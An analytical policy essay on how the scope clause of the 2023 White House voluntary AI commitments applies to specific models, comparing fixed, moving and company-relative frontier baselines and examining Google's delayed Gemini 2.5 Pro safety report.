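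The other text tests don't settle the matter. Ultra leads by 0.3 points on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and by half a point on BIG-Bench-Hard, which consists of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-4 leads by 95.3% to 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so Ultra fails the dominance test. Small changes in training and prompting can reverse even that result. The Gemini Team found that a hundred extra training steps on certain website extracts raised Ultra's score to 96.0% under a different prompt, against 92.3% for GPT-4.

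A simple average of the nine text tests that the team reported favors Ultra, 79.5 to 78.5. But an evaluator could reasonably use the five-shot scores for MMLU, which shrinks the lead to 0.4 points, and could also reasonably leave out HumanEval, which then puts GPT-4 ahead by half a point.

The public can't compare Gemini and GPT-4 by training compute, because the Gemini Team described Gemini's training only as a "significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2, and OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4.

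Still, Gemini Ultra was probably in scope, at least when compared with the models of July 2023. It also handled images, audio and video, and it set the best reported score on all 20 tests in those areas. "Overall" should include those abilities. Google's own claims also support this view, because a company can't easily tell customers that its model outperforms all others and then tell the public that it isn't beyond the frontier.

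### Images, audio, video and code

Using DALL-E 2 as a separate baseline for image generation makes sense, because GPT-4 could not produce such images and an image generator can't answer exam questions.

DALL-E 3 easily qualifies as "overall more powerful" if it is compared only with DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes improvements in image quality and in how closely the image matches the prompt. *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* called it the company's "most capable image model". The system card also reports red-teaming by outside experts, the kind of work that the commitments required for in-scope models.

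But DALL-E 2 was fifteen months old in July 2023 and may not have been the frontier. Midjourney, which didn't sign the commitments, had released version 5 of its image generator that March. As worded, the clause covered DALL-E 3 only if it was more powerful than every released image model, and a comparison with DALL-E 2 can't show that.

Ability and risk are also closely linked in image models. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI noted that more photorealistic images increase risks such as visual misinformation and sexual content involving minors. A model that produces more photorealistic images is therefore more powerful in both senses.

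The clause is harder to apply to models that combine several abilities. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, which already handled text, images and sound. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described the new feature as "significantly more capable" than the DALL-E 3 series. GPT-4o far exceeded DALL-E 2 as an image generator, but as a whole it was an existing model with a new skill. The clause doesn't specify whether to compare image generation alone or the whole model.

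The July text has no named baseline for audio, video or code. It could mean either of two things for audio and video:

- Each kind of output has its own frontier, and DALL-E 2 is just the example for images. A new video generator would then have to beat the best released video generator.
- Only images have a separate frontier. A video generator would then have to be more powerful overall than GPT-4, which no pure video generator could be.

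The first reading is better because, under the second, the watermarking promise would cover almost no specialized audio or video generators. Even under the first reading, a company would have to work out for itself which released model was the best.

Code is different because GPT-4 and Claude 2 both write it. To count as more powerful, a model that only writes code would probably have to beat them overall, which it couldn't do.

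The September text has no separate baseline for image models. In it, the White House referred to the signing company's "current most advanced model", in the singular, so a company that makes both language and image models might have to compare a new image generator with its chatbot's language model.

### Specialized, distilled and tool-using models

Some specialized systems are hard to classify, such as AlphaCode 2, Google's system for competitive programming. Google built it on Gemini Pro, the middle model of the Gemini family, which scored below GPT-4 on eight of the nine text tests in *Gemini*. Its developers tuned Gemini Pro on programming problems, had it generate a huge number of candidate programs, and filtered and ranked them. The system solved 43% of a set of contest problems, compared with 25% for its predecessor, and performed better than an estimated 85% of human entrants.

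Most of the steps after the tuning took place outside the model. A literal reader of the clause would compare only the tuned Gemini Pro with GPT-4, and would probably find Gemini Pro out of scope because it was weaker overall. A reader who compared whole systems might reach a different answer for programming, but would still have to decide how much programming counts toward "overall".

Distillation raises a different problem. Developers distill a model by training it on a larger model's outputs, which passes on some of the larger model's ability at a much lower cost. Google distilled its two Gemini Nano models, which are small enough to run on a phone. The larger Nano model scored 55.8% on MMLU, about 78% of Gemini Pro's score, and was clearly below the baseline in ability.

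A distilled model could also exceed the baseline. Its own training run might use little compute, because most of the compute went into training the larger model that taught it. A compute test would wrongly exempt such a model unless the test also counted the compute used to train the teacher, and the clause gives no reason to include or exclude that compute. An ability test would avoid this problem.

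### Would a capability index settle the question?

In 2023 people mostly compared models by their scores on separate tests. Since then, research groups have built indexes that combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is one of the most careful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

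Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability score and each test, or benchmark, a difficulty and a slope. The slope measures how sharply a test separates models near its level of difficulty. A model's expected score on a test is:

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. It uses no information about compute. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On two tests with a difficulty of about 145, a model rated 150 should score 59% on the one with the shallower slope and 72% on the steeper one.

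This gives "overall" a much clearer meaning, because the weights come from the data and nobody has to decide how much math should count. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension explained about half the variation in scores, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

A weaker second dimension mainly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at tasks that involve acting on a computer and worse at vision and advanced math. This is modest evidence that developers improve different skills separately. If they do, the choice of tests matters a good deal, though it would hardly matter if one underlying ability determined every score.

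GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The two best-known indexes disagreed about whether it was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch index, general | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch index, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
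| Artificial Analysis index, general | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis index, coding agents | 67 | 70 |

The Epoch figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Neither model leads on every measure. Astra is ahead on one general index and behind on the other, largely because the indexes contain different tests. Artificial Analysis' index has nine, listed in *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, including tests of customer support and office work and one that penalizes made-up answers. The coding comparison also reflects differences in tools as well as models, because Astra ran inside OpenAI's coding software and Fable inside Anthropic's.

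The indexes would still give conflicting results under the September text, which compares a model with the same company's earlier models. Astra scored four points higher than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Epoch's index, but no higher on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI signed the July text, so the September test doesn't bind it, but another company could face the same conflicting results.

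An index also doesn't determine how large a lead makes a model "overall more powerful". Epoch AI publishes a range of plausible values around each score, and the commitments don't settle whether a two-point lead is enough when those ranges overlap. Epoch AI estimated that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Two points would then mean tasks about a third longer, a noticeable difference but too small to suggest a new generation of models.

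The same guide lists several other limits:

- Scores can shift when new results come in, even for a model that hasn't changed.
- Developers can train their models to do well on particular tests.
- Highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their field.

The second of these could also work in reverse. A company that wanted to stay out of scope could choose not to tune its model for the tests that count, or publish only its worst results. Commercial pressure makes this unlikely for a flagship model, but it is more likely for a cheaper product that the company doesn't advertise as its best.

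Even a perfect index would measure ability, not risk or usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that the two models then at the top of the Epoch index both failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. The index could still be used for the clause, which depends only on whether one model is more powerful than another. A bigger problem is that the index compares language models, so it can't rank image, audio or video generators.

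Epoch AI's ratings also tend to come too late. Epoch AI rates a model only when it has at least four usable test scores, and outsiders can usually run their tests only after release. A company needs to know before release whether a model is in scope, while there is still time to red-team it. The company could run the tests and estimate the score itself, but it would then be judging its own model again.

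## Did the line stay at July 2023, or move as models improved?

In the July text, the White House referred to "the current industry frontier" and to "currently released models". "Current" could mean current on 21 July 2023, when the companies made their promises, or on the day a new model comes out. Even with a perfect measure of power, this leaves unclear which models a new one has to beat. At first the same models were covered under both meanings, but by the middle of 2024 some of the best-known models in the industry were covered under one and not the other.

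### Two readings of "current"

On the fixed reading, a new model is in scope if it is overall more powerful than every model released by 21 July 2023. A language model has to beat GPT-4 as it was that day, even if stronger models have appeared since.

If the line moves as models improve, a new model is in scope when it is overall more powerful than every model already released. That model then becomes the baseline for the next one.

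Any model that the moving reading covers is also covered by the fixed one, because a model that beats all earlier models also beats those of July 2023. The fixed reading also covers models that beat those of July 2023 but not the best models at the time of their release, and the number of these grows every year.

The five named models are the best evidence for the fixed reading. A list of products is tied to a particular date, and the drafters had kept this one up to date by including Claude 2, which had come out only ten days before the announcement. People usually understand dated promises this way too. A landlord who promised in July 2023 to keep a tenant at the "current rent" could not raise the rent in 2024 and call the new figure current.

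The word "frontier" suggests that the line moved, because a frontier advances as models improve. A drafter who wanted GPT-4 as a permanent bar could have written "more powerful than GPT-4". The five named models are only examples, so they may just show where the frontier stood that week. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, and a 2023 baseline would eventually fall far behind the frontier. Ordinary usage can support this reading too, since an employer that promises to pay the "current mileage rate" means the rate on the day of each trip.

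The purpose of the clause doesn't decide the matter either, because it supports different readings for different pledges. If new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models, a moving baseline makes sense for red-teaming. But a baseline fixed at July 2023 makes more sense for weight security and public reporting. If two models can both help an amateur build a weapon, the public needs safeguards on both, and a thief would gain nearly as much from stealing the second-best model as from stealing the best.

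The moving reading also has a timing problem. Companies promised to guard the unreleased weights of in-scope models, so they have to start during development, before they know what rivals will release. A model could be on course to lead the industry in January and be out of scope by March. If the test applied continuously, a company could stop guarding a model's weights once a rival overtook it. Applying the test once, on release day, is more sensible, but the company would still have to guess until then whether its model was in scope, whereas under the fixed reading it knows the threshold from the start.

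The clause's wording alone slightly favors the fixed reading, because the five models it names would continue to define the threshold. Under the moving reading, they were out of date within a year. But the clause also permits the moving reading, and neither the White House nor the signatories appear to have explained publicly which one they meant. The ambiguity became an issue in 2025, when companies released models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 without safety reports.

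### Second place and small models

Whether the line stayed fixed or moved made little difference at first because the frontier hardly moved. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that most serious users had considered GPT-4 the most capable model for more than a year. Google's Gemini Ultra came close to matching it in December 2023, and in the four weeks before 8 March 2024, four companies released models near or above its level.

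Inflection's experience shows that, under the moving reading, a company that keeps coming second stays out of scope. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (November 2023) introduced a large language model (LLM) that the company called "the second most capable LLM in the world today", behind GPT-4. Inflection had trained it with about 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as Google used for PaLM 2. It beat PaLM 2 on most standard tests and Claude 2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Inflection-2 had therefore overtaken at least two of the five models that the White House named, but it was still out of scope because GPT-4 remained ahead. Inflection boasted in the same announcement of being the first company to sign the July commitments, yet on this reading its promises on testing and reporting did not cover Inflection-2.

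Its next flagship was out of scope too. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) gives the model's average performance as more than 94% of GPT-4's, with 40% of the training compute. In VentureBeat's *Inflection AI launches new model for Pi chatbot, nearly matches GPT-4*, the new model trails on every test listed:

- 63 to 68 on a Hungarian math exam
- 86.3 to 92 on grade-school math problems
- the 85th percentile to the 97th on a physics exam for graduate-school applicants

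Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had six million monthly users by then, and Inflection-2.5 was available to all of them. If the line moved as models improved, a company could release a much stronger flagship model every year without ever having to test it or report on it, as long as another company's model stayed slightly ahead. If the line stayed at July 2023, the exemption would have ended with the first Inflection model to pass GPT-4's level at that time.

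The moving reading also makes coverage depend on release dates. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, as "competitive with" GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a claim to be ahead of them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expected future Llama models to become the industry's most advanced "starting next year", according to BusinessGhana's *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet*. That implies Llama 3.1 405B was not the most advanced when it was released, so it was out of scope on the moving reading.

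Suppose Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in February 2024 instead of July. GPT-4o and the strongest Claude 3 models were not out yet. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* gives Meta's figures, in which Llama scored 87.3% on MMLU against 86.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4. Llama would have had a good claim to lead the industry, and so to be in scope. Yet it would have been no more dangerous in February than it was in July, and because Meta published its weights, any mistake would have been permanent on either date. A company could therefore avoid these pledges by waiting for a rival to release a stronger model first.

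The fixed reading has the opposite weakness, because cheap models eventually pass the level GPT-4 had reached in July 2023. This began within a year. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced a small model that cost over 60% less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model scored 82% on MMLU, below GPT-4's original 86.4%, but 87.2% on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-4 had originally scored 67%. Users comparing chat answers also preferred it to GPT-4, though it is arguable whether it was "overall more powerful".

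By 2026 there was little doubt that even inexpensive models had passed the July 2023 frontier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released that March as the cheapest model in its series, scored 86.9% on the hardest part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 in 2024, had scored about 50%.

Applying a frontier rule to a company's cheapest model would be less of a burden than it seems. The red-teaming promise covers only "major" releases and the reporting promise only "significant" ones, so a company could leave out obscure models. It could also reuse earlier work. OpenAI said GPT-4o mini had the same built-in safeguards as the larger GPT-4o, which more than 70 outside experts had tested, so a short supplement to the larger model's report would probably have satisfied the reporting promise. A low price is also a poor reason to exempt a model, because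 cheap models can be widely used. GPT-4o mini immediately replaced GPT-3.5 for everyone who used ChatGPT for free.

### The September text

When eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023, the White House gave them a different scope clause. Under it, a promise about particular models covers a generative model only if that model surpasses "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The new clause omits the industry frontier and the five models named in July.

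Under the company-relative baseline, a new model is in scope if it is more powerful overall than the best other model the same company has produced, regardless of rivals' models.

The White House did not draw attention to the change. In its fact sheet for the day, it called the new promises a "second round" and left out the scope clause, as it had in July. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, described the promises as "mirroring" those of July. Wang and colleagues noticed that the White House had modified the scope, but they gave no reason for it.

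The likely reason is that, under the July wording, five of the eight promises would probably have had no effect on the new signatories for years. Most of them were far from the industry frontier, and several barely made models at all. The new wording set a threshold for each company that its own next flagship model would exceed.

That widens the scope. Cohere, for example, could no longer skip the promised testing on the grounds that OpenAI had a more capable model. The September text also makes the comparison easier, since a company knows its own models better than its rivals' and can run the same tests on its old and new ones. Product names don't reliably show which models are in scope. Anthropic uses the name Sonnet for its middle tier, but its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3 Opus, the previous top model, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be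 in scope on this test.

The company-relative baseline leaves out two common kinds of release. One is the smaller version of a flagship, such as GPT-4o mini. The other is the sidegrade, a new model that is about as capable as the old one but faster, cheaper or better at some particular task. If a company replaced the model behind its most popular product with a sidegrade, the pledges that used this baseline would not cover the new model, even if millions of people used it.

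The clause can also cover a weak developer's model while exempting a more capable one from a strong developer. The study by Wang and colleagues treated XGen as Salesforce's flagship. The best-known model in that family, XGen-7B, has only seven billion parameters. A slightly better successor would be in scope. If a leading lab had signed the same text, its second-best model would be out of scope, even if it were far more capable than anything Salesforce had made. A frontier limit was supposed to spare small developers and focus on the most dangerous models. The September text does neither, but it does make every signatory responsible for something.

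### "Produced", not "released"

The July clause compares a new model with "released" models, while the September clause compares it with the best model the company has "produced". This change could matter a great deal, because "produced" also covers models that a company has trained but not released.

Suppose a September signatory trains a very strong model, keeps it for internal use, and then sells a weaker one that is still better than anything it has sold before. The weaker model is out of scope because the company has already produced something better. The stronger model is in scope, so the company would have to protect its weights, but the commitments would not require red-teaming or a public report because both duties depend on a public release. The company can therefore launch its best public product without having to test it or report on it under the commitments.

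This was probably an accident of drafting, but the literal reading would cover a common practice, since companies now often train a large model first and distill smaller ones from it for sale. A developer might argue that "produced" means "made available", as when a car company produces a new model.

### Is the September baseline fixed too?

The September clause still contains the word "current", so its baseline could also be either the best model the company had on the day it signed or the best it has when each new model comes out.

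Anthropic did not sign the September text, but its models illustrate the difference. In September 2023 its best model was Claude 2. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three models it announced in March 2024, "performs as well or better than Claude 2" on most text tasks. Haiku would arguably have been in scope if the baseline had stayed at Claude 2, but it was clearly out of scope if the baseline moved, because the much stronger Claude 3 Opus had come out first.

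The September clause is better read as setting a line that moves as models improve. It names no models and no date, and "the current most advanced model" sounds like whichever model is most advanced at the time. A fixed line would also require a record of each company's best model on signing day, and the White House published no such list.

Drafters usually mean the same thing when they use the same word in the same sentence of two versions. If the line set by "current" moves in the September text, it probably moved in the July text too, which modestly supports the moving reading. A defender of the fixed reading can answer that the White House removed the list of names, the main evidence for a fixed date, and that this may have changed the meaning.

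### Ten releases under the three tests

The table applies each test to ten releases, regardless of which text the maker signed. It uses the moving version of the company-relative baseline. "Arguable" means the answer depends on how someone weighs the test results.

| Model | Release | Text its maker signed | Fixed reading | Moving reading | Company-relative baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
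| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | July | Out | Out | In scope |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | July | In scope | Arguable | In scope |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | July | Out | Out | In scope |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | July | Out | Out | Out |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | April 2024 | September | Out | Out | In scope |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | September | Arguable | Out | In scope |
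| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | July | Arguable | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | July | In scope | Out | In scope |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | December 2024 | July | In scope | Out | In scope |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | July | In scope | Out | Out |

Claude 3 Opus is the only model that might count as beyond the frontier if the line moved as models improved. Synthedia's *Anthropic Says it Just Dethroned GPT-4* lists ten text tests on which Anthropic reported a lead over GPT-4. Beebom's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra* shows a tiny lead on MMLU (86.8% to 86.4%) and a large one on HumanEval (84.9% to 67%). Those GPT-4 scores date from March 2023, so they suit a comparison with a line fixed at July 2023.

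If the line moved as models improved, the pledges covered Claude 3 Opus only if it surpassed every other model released by March 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra. In Meta figures published by IBM, Opus leads GPT-4 Turbo by 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.4 points on GPQA. But Gemini Ultra scored higher than Opus on two of five vision tests, and Data Phoenix's *Anthropic announces the new Claude 3 family of models* credited Opus with surpassing only "most of its peers".

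If the line stayed at July 2023, Llama 3.1 405B is in scope, though not by a wide margin, because it was stronger than GPT-4 was at that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its quality as "comparable" to that of leading models such as GPT-4, which could be read as falling short of "more powerful". But by then "GPT-4" usually meant an updated version, and Meta's own scores put Llama ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on both MMLU and GPQA.

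Amazon's Nova Pro is a similar case. Amazon reported that it scored 85.9% on MMLU, about level with GPT-4's original score, but 89% on HumanEval. It could also handle images and video. In Amazon's own comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did better on MMLU, so Nova Pro was not a new industry leader, but it was well ahead of Amazon's earlier Titan models.

Cohere and Nvidia, the two September signatories in the table, are covered only because of the new clause. Cohere compared Command R+ with GPT-4 Turbo mainly on business tasks, such as answering questions from a company's documents. Command R+ scored 75.7% on MMLU, far below the original GPT-4. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B scored about 80%, but Nvidia also reported that human graders found its answers roughly as good as GPT-4 Turbo's, so it is arguable whether the fixed reading would cover it. Both models were their makers' flagships in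 the study by Wang and colleagues, and both were stronger than the companies' earlier models.

The moving reading covers more models than the table suggests. No model in the table is clearly in scope on that reading, but the table is full of runners-up and small models, which are there because the tests give different results for them. A model that clearly led the industry on release would pass all three tests, unless its maker already had a better model it hadn't released. The moving reading would still cover only a handful of models a year, even when dozens come out.

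Whether a company kept its word can depend on which reading is used. Wang and colleagues found that Amazon described its red-teaming of the Nova models but did not publish the results, which the reporting promise requires for in-scope models. Amazon therefore omitted results it had promised to publish if the line stayed at July 2023, but it did not have to publish a report at all if the line moved as models improved.

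Cohere has no such excuse, because Command R+ was in scope under the September text, which Cohere signed. Wang and colleagues found neither safety evaluations nor adversarial test results in the documents they examined. Cohere's remaining defense would be that the release was not "significant", which is hard to maintain about a company's flagship.

### Softer wording in the September text

The White House also changed the text outside the scope clause. The list of red-teaming topics is the same as in July, but companies now give them attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

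For many products this is common sense. Adobe doesn't need to test whether its image generator can copy itself to another computer. But the company decides what is relevant, and for dangerous abilities it would have to decide before running the tests that reveal them. "Use case" is an even weaker standard, because misuse is by definition use the maker did not intend. A company could describe its model as an office assistant and conclude that biological weapons were not relevant to its use case.

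The phrase "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" appears twice, once in the red-teaming promise and once in the information-sharing promise. The reference to laws and regulations adds nothing, since the July text already described the commitments as consistent with existing laws. The reference to contracts does add something, because a company chooses which contracts to sign, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier could limit what it shares about a flaw. In the red-teaming promise, the phrase qualifies the statement that companies understand robust red-teaming to be essential, not the sentence in which they commit to doing it, so its effect there is doubtful.

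A new sentence in the introduction states that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". It adds that how companies prioritize and manage risks under each commitment depends on what each AI system can do. The introduction also describes the subject as "generative AI (foundation) model technology", whereas the July text referred simply to AI technology. These changes give companies grounds to argue that a commitment doesn't fit their business.

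### Companies that build on other people's models

Some September signatories could make that argument honestly. Wang and colleagues scored Palantir on AIP and Scale AI on Donovan, both systems rather than models, because they judged that these companies generally did not build their own models. Scale AI describes Donovan as software for planning military and intelligence operations and for analyzing targets.

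The company-relative baseline works badly for a company that has never produced a generative model, because it has no "current most advanced model" to compare with. Someone could conclude that the company's first model is automatically in scope, since any model is more advanced than none, or that the clause can't apply until the company has a second model. The first reading is better because the second would exempt the model a company makes when it has the least experience.

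The larger gap is in products built on a supplier's model. When the supplier releases a stronger model and Palantir connects it to AIP, Palantir's customers get a more powerful system, but Palantir hasn't produced a new model. The supplier may be out of scope as well, if it signed the July text and wasn't leading the industry. In that case the commitments don't require either company to test the combined system, even if soldiers or intelligence analysts will rely on it.

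It is less clear whether the commitments cover fine-tuned models. A company that retrains Meta's Llama for legal work has changed the model's weights, so it has arguably produced a model. If the result is better overall than the company's previous models, it would be in scope. But most of its ability came from Meta, and the company may know little about how Meta trained Llama.

Wang and colleagues concluded that some commitments "made little sense" for certain signatories, giving the example of guarding model weights at companies that mostly don't develop models. They recommended writing commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain. The White House acknowledged the same problem in the September introduction, in the sentence about different roles, but never worked out which duties belonged to which role.

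### Which text binds which company

The seven July signatories are best held to the July text because they agreed to it. The September text applies to "the company making the commitment" and contains no statement that it replaces the July text. Inflection still referred to "the White House's July 2023 voluntary commitments" in November 2023, two months after the September text came out. The eight September signatories are bound by the September text because they agreed to that version.

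The administration's publications made the July and September commitments look like a single set. Its web page *Administration Actions on AI* described commitments from seven companies, "joined by eight additional companies". Wang and colleagues likewise found that all sixteen signatories had made "essentially the same commitments". The eight promises are the same, but the scope clauses can lead to opposite results for the same model, as Llama 3.1 405B and Nova Pro show. A July signatory might want to adopt the September text to show that it tests every new flagship, but it shouldn't be able to switch between the two texts for each release.

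It is unclear whether Apple signed the July or the September text. It joined on 26 July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says only that it "signed onto the voluntary commitments". In a surviving copy of that fact sheet, none of the links leads to either text. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, commented on the signing in Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024) but didn't mention a version. Crouse (2024), in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety*, described the commitments as "first announced in September 2023", which suggests the September text but may only be a mistake about the date. The September text is more likely because it was the latest version.

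The answer matters for Apple, whose own tests in June 2024 placed the larger of its two new language models behind GPT-4 Turbo. Apple therefore probably owed no report on the models under the July text, but probably did under the September text, because they were its most capable models when it released them to the public that autumn. Apple could still argue that its baseline was fixed on the day it signed. It had already produced the models and shown them to developers by then, so they would be part of the baseline and therefore exempt. Wang and colleagues gave Apple one of the seven points for public reporting, the lowest score of any signatory. If Apple signed the September text and its baseline moved, that score reflects a failure to keep its commitment.

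## Did the clause excuse models released without a safety report in 2025?

In spring 2025, two companies that had signed the July text released prominent models without a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published no model card for three weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it wouldn't publish a system card.

The scope clause did not excuse Google, and Google doesn't appear to have claimed that it did. It excused OpenAI only if the frontier it referred to moved as models improved. If the clause meant the frontier as of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was in scope and OpenAI had committed to publishing a report on it.

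### Three weeks without a model card

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), the launch announcement, called the model Google's "most intelligent". The model led many benchmarks and ranked first on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The announcement described the release as an "experimental version". Developers could use it immediately through Google AI Studio, as could paying users in the Gemini app.

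Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out that the announcement never mentioned safety. It called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and accused Google of breaking its promise to the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models might soon be able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini was better than those models, the public had good reason to ask whether it posed the same risk.

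On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run the safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for production. TIME later pointed out that Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's statement.

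Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He noted that it lacked detailed results from red-teaming, such as attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

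On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June. The dispute resumed on 29 August, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, of breaking its safety promises.

### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro beyond the frontier?

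Transformer called the model "clearly in scope", and Nolan and Kahn thought it "almost certainly" was. Both relied on Google's claims about the model's benchmark results.

On the fixed reading, the pledges clearly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was far stronger than GPT-4 had been in July 2023. On the moving reading, the pledges covered it only if it was more powerful overall than every model released by 25 March 2025. It led LMArena and standard tests of math and science. It scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many subjects, which was the best result for a model without tools.

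Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed a rival on at least one test. It scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, while The Decoder put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 70%. But the word "overall" in the clause allows for a weakness in one area, so the pledges almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro on the moving reading.

In the statements that reporters published, Google never argued that the model fell short of the frontier, which would have contradicted its advertising. In *Gemini 2.5*, a follow-up announcement that May, it even gave frontier status as a reason for more caution. It delayed the wide release of Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer, to do more safety evaluations "because we're defining the frontier".

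### Does an experimental release count?

Doshi's explanation was about the kind of release, not the power of the model. The reporting promise covers "all new significant model public releases within scope", so an experimental release would be exempt if it were not public or not significant.

The idea behind this defense is reasonable. A company may want to test an unfinished model with a limited group and use their feedback to change it before most people use it. A full report on a version that will last two weeks could be out of date almost immediately. If Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to a few hundred invited testers, it could fairly have said that it had not yet released the model publicly.

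But Google opened the model to the public on the first day and to all its free users within about a week. It's also hard to see how releasing a company's most intelligent model to hundreds of millions of people could be insignificant. The July text has no exception for models labeled experimental. If it did, a company could postpone its reports just by keeping the label.

Google's later conduct also weakened the defense by showing that it could report on an experimental model. When it published the model card in April, it still called the model a "preview" and had not launched a final version. Google explained in a revised card that the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now appear as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", which means the April card described the version released on 25 March.

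OpenAI had shown the same thing in February. It released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published a system card at launch.

Google also told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". That policy fits poorly with a promise covering "all" new significant releases within its scope. Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

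### The missing deadline

Google's best defense under the July text is that companies promised to publish reports "for" their new releases, but the text doesn't specify when. Google's spokespeople only hinted at this defense with the word "forthcoming". A report that appears 22 days after a release is still a report for that release. Google was late by the industry's usual standard, but on a literal reading it broke no promise to the White House.

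The purpose of the promise suggests that reports were due at release. The companies begin it by acknowledging that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no model card. Most readers would also assume that a company promising a safety report means to publish it when the product comes out, and a company that intended something else could have said so.

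A company could never break a promise with no time limit, because it could always say the report was on its way. US courts usually avoid this problem in contracts by requiring performance within a reasonable time. The commitments aren't a contract, but it is sensible to read them the same way. What counts as reasonable is debatable. A strict same-day rule might push evaluators to rush, although a company can avoid that by releasing the model later. Doshi had said the tests were already finished, which makes a three-week wait harder to justify.

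The content of the first card is a bigger problem for Google than its date. The July text requires companies to publish the results of adversarial tests, which Bankston found missing from the card. If the document of 28 April included them, Google took 34 days to publish what it had promised. Bankston suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might now be holding back results until a model reached all its users.

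OpenAI released a strong new model, o3, on the day Google published its model card. If the clause covered only models that were ahead of their rivals on the day the report was published, a company could delay a report until a rival overtook it and then no longer have to publish it. This is another reason to apply the test once, on the day a model is released.

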